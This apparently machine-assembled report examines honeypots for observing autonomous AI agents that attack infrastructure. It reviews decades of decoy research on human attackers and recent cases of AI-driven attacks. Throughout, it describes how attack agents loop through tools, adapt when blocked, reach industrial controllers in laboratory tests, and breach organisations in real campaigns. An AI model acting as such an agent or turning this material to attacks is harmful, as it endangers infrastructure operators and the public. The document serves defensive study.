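# Honeypots for observing autonomous AI agents that attack infrastructure: what carries over from decoys built for human attackers

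## What is a honeypot, and what is an autonomous AI attack agent?

A honeypot is a decoy computer system that a defender sets up for attackers to break into, in order to watch them. No employee or customer uses it, so anyone who connects has either done so by mistake or has bad intentions. Honeypots are useful mainly because nearly every connection to them is worth investigating, whereas on an ordinary server the defender has to find a few hostile connections among many legitimate ones. Companies run honeypots inside their own networks as alarms, and researchers put them on the open internet to learn which flaws attackers target and what they do after breaking in.

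Most of what defenders know about building honeypots comes from watching people and the scripts people write. In 2026, attacks by large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, became common enough to matter. These attackers run hacking tools and decide for themselves what to try next. The old rules about realism, bait and logging may not hold for them. This matters most for decoys that pose as power station or waterworks equipment, because a mistaken rule there could cause defenders to miss an attack with physical consequences.

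### What a honeypot does

A honeypot has to do four things. It has to attract attackers, which on the internet may take only an open port and time. It has to convince them that it is real for long enough that they do something worth observing. It has to record what they do somewhere they cannot erase it. And it has to contain them, because a honeypot that an intruder can use to attack a third party is a liability for its owner. Containing attackers makes it harder to convince them. A honeypot that blocks all outgoing traffic is safer but behaves less like a real system, which can send traffic anywhere.

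A honeypot's interaction level is how much an attacker can do on it. At the low end is a scripted login prompt that records every username and password and rejects them all. There is nothing behind it to break into, so the defender learns little beyond which passwords attackers are guessing. In the middle is an emulated controller, which is software that answers in an industrial protocol as a particular make of controller would, gives a plausible model number, and returns sensor readings from a table or a simple simulation. An attacker can read values and perhaps write new ones, but only in ways the programmer foresaw. At the high end is a real controller wired to a model plant, such as a laboratory water tank with a pump and a level sensor. If the attacker switches off the pump, the water level really drops. This kind of honeypot costs money and needs upkeep, and an attacker who takes it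 over has a real computer to misuse.

Fidelity is how closely a honeypot matches the real system in its protocol, device, network and physical process. It usually rises with the amount of interaction the honeypot allows, but not always. A real controller with nothing attached to it lets an attacker do almost anything, but its readings never change.

A lure is anything a defender places to draw an attacker in or onward, such as an exposed service, a password, or a file that seems to hold network diagrams. A honeytoken, also called a canary credential, is a fake credential or record that reveals an intruder when it is later used. For example, a defender might leave a password that opens nothing of value in a configuration file. If someone tries the password, the defender knows that someone has read the file. Honeytokens work on real servers as well as on decoys, and an attacker needs little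 more than curiosity to trigger one.

### Operational technology and the PLC

Operational technology, or OT, means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment in industries such as power, water and manufacturing. The main device is the programmable logic controller, or PLC, a rugged industrial computer. Typically many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs a short program on the readings, and sets its pumps, valves and motors accordingly. Someone who can write to a PLC's memory can therefore change what a machine does. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, lists the possible results: halted production, damaged equipment, stolen process recipes, and injuries where an attacker manipulates safety interlocks or emergency shutdown systems.

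OT is also more fragile than most office networks. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that unexpected traffic and commands can upset industrial systems, so even a failed attack may disrupt essential operations. Sabin adds that many operators cannot tolerate the interruptions that testing and upgrades might bring. This is a good argument for decoys, which let defenders study how an attacker treats a water plant without exposing a live one.

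### How an attack agent works

The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) uses IBM's definition of agentic AI as a system that "can accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision". An attack agent is an agentic system in which a language model chooses attack steps and carries them out through tools, with little or no human direction.

The model alone cannot attack anything, because all it produces is text. A second piece of software, the harness (some researchers call it a scaffold), supplies the tools, handles their output and runs the control loop. One turn of the loop goes like this:

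1. The harness sends the model the operator's goal, a description of the available tools, and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model reads all this and writes a reply. The reply often contains some reasoning in ordinary language, and then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a certain tool with certain settings.
3. The harness picks the tool call out of the reply and runs the tool against the target.
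4. The harness adds the tool's output to the record and sends the longer record back to the model.

The loop continues until the model reports that it is done, the budget runs out, or the operator steps in. An agent reads the result of each step before choosing the next, whereas a conventional script can react only at the points where its author foresaw a choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example from a simulated attack in the summer of 2025. Its researchers had equipped Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, with a tool for getting past a Windows security feature. The tool sometimes failed, and in one run Claude read a failure report and switched to a different known technique.

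The last step in the list matters most for a honeypot. All of an agent's information about a target arrives as tool output, so a honeypot can influence the agent only through that output.

Larger systems divide the work among several agents. In ARTEX, the attack framework that dominates the public record of late 2026, the operator supplies a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry out the tasks with security tools. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an analysis by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, reports that the framework keeps assets, findings and progress in a shared graph. An agent that visits a honeypot may therefore be a worker carrying out a single task from a plan held elsewhere.

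It is therefore misleading to call the model the attacker. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Academic tests now also evaluate models together with their harnesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten human professionals with six existing AI agents and their own new scaffold, ARTEMIS (a different program from ARTEX), on a live network. Each AI entrant was a model running in a harness.

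### What the defender sees

A honeypot receives the requests and commands that an agent sends through its tool calls, and it returns responses. The model's reasoning doesn't reach the honeypot because it stays in the harness's log, on the attacker's machine and perhaps with the company that serves the model.

A honeypot's logs don't record an agent's reasoning, just as they never recorded a human intruder's thoughts. A defender who captures a whole script knows everything it would have done, but can't learn this about an agent in the same way, because the agent's next step depends on a decision it has not yet made. Much of the agent's deliberation is written down, often at great length, but the defender sees none of it.

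The recorded commands also do not necessarily show that an agent sent them. Security teams commonly classify hostile behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Anthropic mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity to the catalogue, and every one fitted an existing category. The most dangerous actors stood out because an AI agent strung the techniques together and changed course in real time without human intervention, and the catalogue has no entry for that. A honeypot log that lists techniques could therefore look much the same for a skilled person and for an agent.

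What the public knows about how real attack agents reason comes largely from attackers' mistakes. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes one case, which Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published in July 2026. The operator sent a single instruction over the messaging service Telegram. The agent then searched for targets itself, weighing the severity of each flaw against how widely people used the product, and chose one that "looks extremely promising". Unit 42 could read this because the agent had started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed the whole operation.

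The security company Check Point made a similar but larger find of ten misconfigured ARTEX consoles that exposed their full databases. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) describes the find. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the operator set 292 objectives, and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages and produced 230 findings without further prompting. In other cases, operators did step in, mostly to check progress or ask whether a target had been compromised, and occasionally to change priorities.

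That cryptocurrency campaign earned its operator nothing. The agents found serious vulnerabilities, but they sometimes took a successful reply from a web service to mean that they had stolen the money, even though nobody had set out to fool them. This shows that an agent can mistake a failed theft for a successful one, but it is only one campaign, and a decoy usually has to stay convincing for longer than a single reply.

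### Three meanings of "AI honeypot"

People use "AI honeypot" to mean three different things. It can mean a honeypot for catching AI agents, though the decoy itself may be conventional. It can mean a honeypot that uses a language model to write its replies, so that even unforeseen commands get plausible answers; its visitors may all be people and ordinary scripts. Or it can mean a honeypot that poses as an AI service, such as a model server apparently left open, to see who tries to steal computing time or data.

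One system can be several of these at once, such as a fake controller that waits for AI attackers and answers them with model-written replies. The evidence for each is separate, though. If a language model imitates a Linux terminal well enough to fool students, that is only weak evidence that it would fool an attack agent. Similarly, a count of visitors to a fake chatbot doesn't show how many of them were AI.

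### AI in attacks on infrastructure so far

News reports tend to conflate AI-assisted attacks with autonomous ones. In an AI-assisted attack, people choose the targets and run the operation, and they use a model to write code or look things up. In an autonomous attack, the model chooses and carries out the steps. The two kinds of attack interact with a honeypot very differently. When the attack is an AI-written script, the model has done its work beforehand, and it receives the honeypot's responses only if the attacker goes back and asks for a better version.

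The advisory on Siemens controllers that NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on August 19, 2026 describes AI-assisted attacks. Attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed Siemens S7 PLCs. They had AI write exploitation scripts from public information and disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The tools could read and write a controller's memory and its program. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably conducting persistent reconnaissance, testing their techniques on specific models and preparing for later disruption. The most targeted sectors included energy, water, chemicals and critical manufacturing. The agencies believe AI has dramatically cut the expertise and time needed to build such tools and lets attackers revise their code quickly.

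The advisory does not describe a model that decides for itself how to attack a plant. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) therefore slightly overstates AI's role, although the article makes clear that people were using AI to help them. It also quotes Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, whose main lesson from the episode is that operators should stop giving attackers a path to critical systems, which has little to do with AI.

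The main evidence for autonomous attacks is ARTEX, an open-source tool for authorised security testing that a developer published in July 2026 under the pseudonym Autumn-27. Criminals and spies began using it almost at once. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates the misuse to "at least August" and lists energy, finance, government and defence among the targeted sectors. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and a compromise involving customers of a cloud backup service opened the way to more than 2,250 further organisations' accounts. The developer withdrew the code on October 8, but copies remain in circulation, and researchers have since deliberately run ARTEX against honeypots.

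It is harder to say how much of this activity there is. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted the framework, 1,608 of them live and publicly reachable at the time of the research. These are installations, some of which presumably belong to testers with permission. The campaign described in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, gives a better idea of the pace. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a hacking group with links to China. According to Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), the group went after more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days in October, and in one intrusion the planning alone used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Trent stresses that a human operator was directing the agents, so this case falls between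 assisted and fully autonomous attacks. The yield was modest for the effort, with only nine organisations having confirmed activity after the break-in, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

By early December US officials were linking ARTEX to breaches of systems that the CIA and the FBI use, although Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, notes that their significance was unclear. Constantin also quotes Joe Lin, who runs the offensive cyber firm Twenty, on what attackers give up for such speed: "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth". The FBI likewise describes ARTEX traffic as noisy enough to set off alerts, but so fast that defenders have little time to act on them. Honeypots seem promising for observing an attacker that tries many ways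 in quickly and noisily, since it has more chances to touch a decoy.

None of this amounts to an autonomous attack on a controller. The methods the FBI lists for ARTEX's break-ins and spread through networks target web applications, cloud accounts and Windows domains, which are all ordinary corporate systems. Energy companies have these too, so one could be on the list of targets without an intruder having reached its turbine controllers.

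Agents have reached controllers in the laboratory. In October 2026 Booz Allen reported tests in an isolated OT lab, where AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment. Sources differ on what the fastest reported time, just over 16 minutes, covers. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, applies it to both breaching the control network and manipulating the equipment, whereas Townsend applies it only to getting from a foothold at the network's edge to the control network.

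A perfect score in eight scenarios probably reflects the ability of the best models more than that of AI in general. The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks, but not carry them out. Sabin reports that in 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos also counted as frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best US model with openly downloadable weights succeeded 5.2% of the time, and the best foreign one 36.2%. Frenos used a fairly simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a more capable one could have raised the scores. Operators of a honeypot that poses as a PLC should therefore expect agents of very uneven skill, and the weaker ones may fail for reasons unrelated to the decoy.

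## What did honeypots for human attackers teach about realism and bait?

Defenders need to know how people and scripts react to decoys before they can judge whether an AI agent's reaction is unusual. They have more than 35 years of experience to draw on. *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things* (Vetterl, 2020) traces the idea to Clifford Stoll, who in 1989 described a fake computing environment that existed only to monitor and track intruders. It credits the word "honeypot" to Lance Spitzner, who in 2001 defined it as a "security resource whose value lies in being probed, attacked or compromised".

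Spitzner's definition doesn't mention realism, and a crude decoy still raises an alarm when an intruder probes it once and leaves. Realism becomes important when the defender wants the intruder to stay and do more. Because realism takes effort, the defender has to decide how much is enough.

One early approach was to imitate only what attackers look at. Niels Provos published Honeyd in 2004. According to Vetterl and Clayton's *Bitter Harvest* (2018), it simulates computers, including the low-level network behaviour that scanning tools use to identify a machine. The simulated computers look like ordinary ones to a scanner, but have no real operating system.

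According to Han, Kheir and Balzarotti (2018), in *Deception Techniques in Computer Security*, Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the honeytoken, a form of bait, in 2003. Spitzner then widened the term to any digital resource "whose value lies in the unauthorized use of that resource", such as a bogus social security number.

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applied the idea to stolen passwords. Websites normally store each password as a hash, a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, but thieves who copy the file can often work out the weaker passwords by guessing. In this scheme, the website stores several false passwords, called honeywords, beside the real one for each account. A thief who unscrambles all of them still has to pick one to log in with. A separate server, the honeychecker, records which password is real and raises an alarm if anyone submits a false one. Because that record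 is kept on a separate server, stealing the password file doesn't reveal which password is real. If an account had 19 honeywords and the thief couldn't tell them from the real password, a single guess would set off the alarm 95% of the time.

Honeywords work even when a thief knows about the scheme, because the thief must either risk detection or leave the account alone, and the defender gains either way. But realism matters even for a decoy that is only a short string, because the false passwords have to look like ones a person would choose.

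### Most visitors are scripts

How realistic a honeypot needs to be depends on who visits it, and some researchers badly overestimated how many of the visitors were people. In an experiment reported in 2014, David Maimon and colleagues let intruders break in to computers at an American university by guessing login details over SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a server remotely. Some of the computers then displayed a warning that the system was under surveillance and that unauthorised users faced penalties. Sessions on those computers ended sooner, and several later studies reported similar effects, which seemed to show that warnings deterred intruders.

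Vetterl repeated the experiment on the same university's network, for a year instead of two months, and added a third group of computers that displayed meaningless Latin filler text of the same length as the warning. Intruders got into 410 computers and started 3,795 sessions. Neither the warning nor the filler had a statistically significant effect on how long the sessions lasted, probably because hardly anyone was there to read them. The logs contained no keystrokes in 3,619 of the sessions, about 95%, and the other 176 sessions came from only 25 internet addresses. A script can't interpret a warning, but an unexpected block of text can prevent it from detecting the expected prompt. Vetterl thinks the earlier studies had measured something like this.

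These honeypots were full working computers, so a high interaction level doesn't guarantee human visitors. It did let the defender see what a script did after getting in, which a honeypot that rejects every password can't record. Vetterl logged 1,690 commands and 308 downloads of additional software, and in 999 sessions the intruder ran commands to delete the record of what it had typed.

In a second experiment Vetterl tried to count the people directly. Fifty honeypots at the University of Cambridge accepted ten common username and password pairs. Anyone who logged in then had to type a digit shown on the screen, which is easy for a person but stopped the scripts of the time. In a year the honeypots received 23.3 million connections, of which 78,493 used a valid login. Visitors typed the digit 99 times. Vetterl invited them to fill in a survey about their motives. Four opened it and nobody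 completed it.

The true number of interested people may be somewhat higher than 99. A script that couldn't get past the digit had no working computer to report to its owner, so some people who would have come later may never have heard of the machine. But this is unlikely to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Low-interaction honeypots tend even more strongly to record automated traffic, because they can observe only scanning and login attempts, which attackers have automated. Scanning tools can cover the whole internet in minutes. Mirai, malware that has taken over more than 600,000 devices such as routers and cameras, picks addresses roughly at random and tries common passwords on them. A person who might have come afterwards to use the machine has no reason to do so, because there is nothing behind a low-interaction honeypot's login prompt.

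Medium-interaction honeypots are a little more realistic because they also imitate what happens after the login. The developers of Cowrie, a popular SSH honeypot, imitate only the commands that attackers actually use. In January 2018, Cowrie imitated 34 commands, some of them only partly. This approach is sensible when most visitors run the same few scripts, but it makes the honeypot realistic only to visitors who behave like previous ones.

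Vetterl concludes that a convincing environment for people to explore matters less than it used to, and that developers should work harder to get the low-level network protocols exactly right.

### How easily attackers can recognise a honeypot

Most low- and medium-interaction honeypots did badly on that measure. Their developers usually rely on ready-made software libraries to handle the network protocol. Protocol standards leave some details open, so two programs can follow the same standard and still behave slightly differently. Vetterl and Clayton systematically compared the responses of honeypots and real servers, and found that none of the honeypots behaved exactly like the server it imitated. They could recognise a honeypot from its protocol behaviour alone, without logging in.

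Vetterl and Clayton then surveyed the internet and, by January 2018, had found 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds at 6,125 addresses. Of these, 3,660 posed as web servers, 2,779 as SSH servers and 1,166 as servers for Telnet, an older protocol for remote login. For the SSH honeypots, the method got about 1.8% of cases wrong when false positives and false negatives were balanced. Operators were unlikely to notice the survey, because it left no meaningful log entries on the honeypots they tested.

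Many operators had also neglected their honeypots. Of the SSH honeypots, 27% had gone 31 months without an update. By Vetterl and Clayton's figures, these all ran Kippo, a program whose author had stopped developing it in 2015 and was recommending Cowrie instead. A technique published in 2014 could still identify 72% of the Kippo honeypots. Cowrie operators kept theirs more up to date, but only about half had installed improvements from seven months earlier.

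The developers disagreed about how much it matters if a honeypot can be recognised. The company behind MTPot, a honeypot for catching Mirai, accepted that being recognisable was a vulnerability but argued that MTPot still did its job, because Mirai doesn't check for honeypots. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, offered a tool for telling honeypots from real industrial systems, but the tool misclassified every honeypot in the survey as a real system. So a honeypot that one visitor can easily recognise may still fool another. Vetterl and Clayton showed what a careful attacker could do, but did not measure how many attackers bother. They expected those who did to blacklist the honeypot's address, which would force its owner to move it.

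Their long-term remedy is to run the same code as the real service, and they built a modified SSH server that does this for Cowrie. This doesn't make what an attacker finds after logging in any more realistic, and in an industrial honeypot that includes a whole physical process.

### Which bait attracts people

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) tested ideas for bait with a questionnaire, because building a honeypot for each one is slow. The 47 participants were 35 security professionals and 12 players of hacking competitions. They saw short texts like those an attacker sees when exploring a system, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. They marked the lines they would attack, in order, and the lines they thought were traps, or they could mark nothing. Of the 174 texts, 71 contained one of 25 types of trap, 23 contained one of 19 types of real weakness, and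 80 were ordinary.

Participants fell for the trap in 37% of their answers and recognised it in 15%. They picked out the real weaknesses somewhat more often, in 44% of answers, which suggests that the best bait closely imitates a real flaw. These figures should be read with some caution, because participants also marked something to attack in 44% of their answers to the ordinary texts. Some said afterwards that they thought it better to mark too much than too little. Participants also knew from the start that there would be traps, which real intruders usually don't.

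Bait worked best when it was noticeable but not obvious. A file called "passwords.txt" attracted plenty of attention, but many participants recognized it as a trap. Participants mostly overlooked the subtlest traps, attacking them in at most 14% of answers. Some ordinary files worked better as bait than the traps did. Participants marked the file that records a user's past commands as something to attack 151 times, and never as a trap.

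To check these preferences against real behaviour, Kahlhofer and colleagues compared their ranking of three file names with the results of an earlier experiment, in which other researchers had placed the files on public file-sharing services and counted download attempts. The order of popularity was the same, which is encouraging, but three items would fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

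Kahlhofer and colleagues found that traps distracted people from real weaknesses, which is the result that matters most for defence. Participants saw the same text twice, once with only the real weakness and once with a trap added. In 216 pairs of answers, participants marked the real weakness 87 times without the trap and 68 times with it, a drop of about 22%. The researchers tested this with only five types of trap, and the drop was statistically significant for just two of them individually. They also did not test adding a harmless line instead of a trap, so part of the effect could come from giving people more to read.

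When participants marked several lines to attack and one of them was a trap, they marked the trap first only 36% of the time. Kahlhofer and colleagues suspect this partly reflects people reading from top to bottom, and advise against drawing conclusions from the result.

### What decoys and warnings do to experts

The best evidence about skilled human attackers comes from the Tularosa study of professional red teamers, specialists whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. Its designers believed it was the largest study of its kind with such specialists (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019, *The Tularosa Study*). *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results, which cover 123 of the 139 experts who took part.

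Each participant spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. The researchers told participants to act as a group of hackers who already had a foothold and to find out as much as possible without spoiling later operations. Two of the four groups also had 50 decoys on the network. One group with decoys and one without received a one-sentence warning, "There may be deception on the network."

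The decoys were about as simple as decoys can be. They looked like real machines in a scan, but every attack on them failed.

| Group | People | Successful exploits reported (mean) | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines (mean) | People who copied out valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
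| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

EternalBlue is an attack on a well-known Windows flaw, which the researchers had deliberately left open on several machines. Participants who faced decoys got less far on all three measures than those who didn't, although the difference in copied files narrowly missed statistical significance. In the groups with decoys, 52% of the commands that contained a network address were aimed at a decoy. Every participant in those groups also set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, which is perhaps the most useful finding for a defender.

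Only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys, so very low fidelity was enough against experts with a day to spend. The same participant mistook several real machines for decoys and reported that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

Tularosa doesn't show that a warning alone has the same effect as a warning combined with decoys. People who received the warning but had no decoys reported fewer successes than the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and both groups made practically the same number of EternalBlue attacks on real machines. Some of the people warned did blame deception for their failures, even though their network contained no decoys. One complained of spending most of the day going down rabbit holes.

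The finding that a warning slows people down comes from an earlier pilot study, in which researchers told participants specifically to expect decoys and this slowed their first actions. The closest result in Tularosa is that warned participants took an average of 175 minutes to select a real machine to attack, against 129 minutes for the others, but this too was only a trend (p = .072). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the two studies differed because Tularosa's vaguer warning may have made people want to look for the deception, and because its simulated network was too tidy. A real network has faults and oddities that give a nervous intruder more to suspect. Both explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence for either yet.

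Combining the warning with decoys had a clearer effect. People who received both touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for people who faced decoys without a warning. They also triggered more alerts overall. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the other group, so they seem to have searched more widely but committed themselves less. This is an improvement for a defender who wants an early alarm, but may not be for one who wants to watch an intruder at length.

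Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that decoys may work better when attackers know about them, which would overturn the older view that deception has to stay hidden. Their results point that way but leave some room for doubt. The researchers ran many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space. They also counted a faster approach to the decoys as a success, reasoning that participants were hunting for the deception, though a slower approach could equally have counted as a success because it delayed the attack. Participants had one day, whereas more than half said a typical job takes them a week or longer, and they faced no consequences if caught.

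A smaller body of evidence supports the finding that deception impedes experts. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues (2020) tampered with the output of certain commands on the target computers without telling the participants. Fewer of them stole the data they were after, those who did took longer, and participants reported more confusion and surprise.

### What these results assume about the attacker

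Bait relies on the attacker's curiosity. The Tularosa participants who had been warned about deception were curious enough to go looking for it when they should have avoided it, and one said, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". An attacker that pursued a narrow objective and ignored everything else would be harder to tempt.

Fatigue and frustration also contribute to the effect of decoys on human attackers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite studies at the US National Security Agency that linked both to worse performance in cyber operations. In their own study, participants who faced decoys without a warning produced nearly three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers think these people kept retrying an attack that couldn't work and blamed their tools or themselves. These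 effects depend on an attacker who fixates on one explanation and performs worse after hours of failure.

Attackers would check for honeypots because they fear exposure. As Vetterl and Clayton point out, they don't want to disclose their methods, exploits and tools. A warning banner relies on a similar fear, of punishment. The Honeyquest and Tularosa experiments are weak evidence about these fears because no participant risked arrest or the loss of a valuable exploit. The field studies are also weak evidence because they mostly recorded scripts, which feel no fear.

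How much a decoy hinders attackers also depends on how much time they have. Someone who has to finish by the evening loses time they need when they run commands on a decoy. An attacker with a month to spare, or one who could examine all 100 machines at once, would lose much less, and might also have time to work out which 50 were fake.

The alarm relies on legitimate users never touching a decoy, as Srinivasa and colleagues (2023) state. That assumption is less safe on the open internet than inside a company. Vetterl and Clayton contacted thousands of honeypots without meaning any harm, and an operator who noticed could have taken them for attackers. Their scanning machine hosted a web page explaining the experiment, but the operator would have had to visit it to learn that the scans were harmless.

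## How realistic must an industrial honeypot be?

Crude decoys were enough to slow down the experts in the Tularosa study. But people who build industrial honeypots usually want to learn what an intruder would do to a plant, and they can't learn that if the intruder sees no sign of one.

### Four layers of fidelity

Suppose a decoy poses as a pump controller at a waterworks. Its builders can work on four layers of realism more or less separately.

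Protocol replies are the most basic layer. A program that asks for the water level in the controller's industrial protocol should get a correctly formed answer. Device identity and behaviour covers everything else that marks the controller as a particular make and model, such as its serial number, its built-in web page, how it handles network connections, and whether an engineer can load a new control program into it. The surrounding network consists of the other devices that would be on the controller's network in a real waterworks, including an engineer's workstation, a router, and a human-machine interface (HMI), the screen where operators watch and control the plant. The last layer is the physical process. If someone switches off the pump, the water level should fall at a believable speed, and the flow and pressure readings should change with it.

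The later layers generally take more work, and most published honeypots leave out at least one of them.

### From emulated to real controllers

Conpot, an open-source program, mainly imitates protocol replies. By default it poses as a Siemens S7-200 controller, but an operator can turn it into something else by editing a configuration file. GasPot is a single script that imitates a fuel tank gauge, and the operator can change the tank's name, volume and temperature. *Caught in the Act* (Hilt, Maggi and colleagues) explains that the security company Trend Micro created GasPot in 2015 to deploy many gauges that looked different from each other but responded like real ones.

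Both programs are free and run on an ordinary computer, so a defender can afford many copies. Ferretti, Pogliani and Zanero deployed a network of Conpot-based decoys to find out how much interest industrial systems attract on the internet.

They are much weaker on the device layer. López Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2020), in *HoneyPLC*, ran common tools against both. The network scanner Nmap identified them as Linux computers and didn't mention an industrial device. Siemens's own programming software connected to Conpot but then timed out, and neither honeypot could accept a control program. These decoys can therefore record that someone asked a controller a question, but not how that person would have reprogrammed it. (How often AI agents recognise Conpot and GasPot as fake is a separate question.)

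HoneyPLC, built by López Morales and colleagues, tries to imitate the device layer accurately in software. A profiling tool queries a real PLC over the network and copies its web page, status data and low-level network behaviour. This took about five minutes for each of three Siemens models, plus some manual repairs to the copied web pages. The honeypot can then run without the PLC on a small rented server. The team also profiled an Allen-Bradley and an ABB controller, but HoneyPLC doesn't support the protocols that engineers use to load programs into those two, so it imitates them less fully.

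HoneyPLC's most distinctive feature is that it saves a copy of any control program a visitor uploads to one of its Siemens models. This worked in the team's own tests, but nobody uploaded a program during the five months that the team then kept three HoneyPLC servers on the internet. The servers recorded over 5 GB of data, including thousands of requests for web pages and status data, 235 attempts to log in to the web pages, and four commands to stop the imitated S7-300.

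López Morales and colleagues also found that Shodan's honeypot detector scored HoneyPLC about as well as real controllers. This is weak evidence of realism because the detector gave Conpot the same score as two of the three HoneyPLC models, and it had misclassified every honeypot in Vetterl and Clayton's survey.

HoneyPLC has no physical process, which its designers list as a limitation. The same problem probably affects PLCpot, a framework by Qasim, Raza and Ahmed (2025) that imitates controllers by analysing and replaying their network traffic. Recorded traffic can supply authentic answers, but it presumably can't show the effect of a command that nobody sent during the recording. Some newer honeypots have a language model write the replies instead of relying on a recording, but this raises other problems.

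Pironti, Furfaro and colleagues (2025), in *ICSLure*, chose to use a real PLC, a Siemens S7-1200, and simulate everything it controls. In their main example, the PLC runs a wind turbine that exists only as a computer model:

1. An online weather service supplies the wind speed at the turbine's supposed location, and the software adds small variations.
2. The model calculates how fast the rotor turns in that wind.
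3. A small interface board converts the wind and rotor speeds into voltages and feeds them to the PLC's sensor inputs.
4. The PLC's control program decides whether to release the brakes, generate power or slow down, and its output goes back to the model.

If an intruder stops the PLC, the brakes engage and the turbine's power output drops. A virtual router and a Windows workstation with engineering software complete the network.

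Pironti and colleagues rate the cost of this approach as "High", compared with "Medium" for earlier high-interaction honeypots, but give no price. The interface uses cheap electronics, but the installation also includes the PLC, commercial simulation software and a server with 256 GB of memory. The team also had to write a simplified control program because they had no real one. They destroy and rebuild the installation whenever an attacker infects a machine, which requires a lot of automation. *A Survey of Honeypots and Honeynets for Internet of Things* (2021) describes an earlier honeypot by Piggin and Buffey that also combined a real PLC with a simulated process.

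It is less clear how much realism the turbine adds. Pironti and colleagues call ICSLure "virtually indistinguishable" from a working system, mainly because other researchers had tested an idle PLC with a honeypot detection tool and it passed as real. Pironti's team couldn't test ICSLure the same way because the tool isn't publicly available. Even if they could, the tests wouldn't show whether a simulated process makes a difference, because an idle PLC already passes.

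ICSLure logged the attacks that Pironti and colleagues staged against it, including FrostyGoop, malware that sabotages equipment through Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol. The researchers then left the system on the internet for 30 days. It collected over 2 GB of traffic, with many automated scans but no targeted attack. They suspect that its university address may have put some attackers off.

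### A fake factory and a fake waterworks

Trend Micro's factory had a far more elaborate setting. Hilt and colleagues invented a company, MeTech, that supposedly built prototypes for military, aviation and manufacturing customers. It had a website, two phone numbers with recorded greetings, and four employees with AI-generated faces. The factory consisted of four real PLCs from three manufacturers, an HMI, a workstation for programming an industrial robot, another for programming the PLCs, and a file server. The physical process was simpler. Programs in the PLCs made the readings rise and fall as they would when a motor or heater starts and stops, and added small random fluctuations.

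The team monitored the factory from May 6 to December 31, 2019. In that time, 9,452 internet addresses contacted it, 610 of them linked to known scanning services. About a month after the launch, the team allowed anyone to control the robot workstation remotely without a password. Intruders used it to mine cryptocurrency and to commit fraud, in one case by turning someone else's airline miles into gift cards. Two intruders infected it with ransomware, and another renamed the files to imitate a ransomware attack.

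Hardly anyone took an interest in the industrial equipment. Apart from some unrecognised data sent to one PLC, the controllers received only identification requests of the kind that standard scanning scripts send. Nobody attacked the PLC programming workstation, although it had the same administrator password as the exposed machines. The team also uploaded network diagrams and other sensitive files to a public antivirus service, as a careless victim might, but saw no attack they could link to the leak.

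On three days in December, visitors operated the plant. They started the factory, ran the machine that stacks goods on pallets, stopped the conveyor belt and shut everything down. They did all this from the HMI, so they tested only the realism of its screen, which had plausible controls and numbers.

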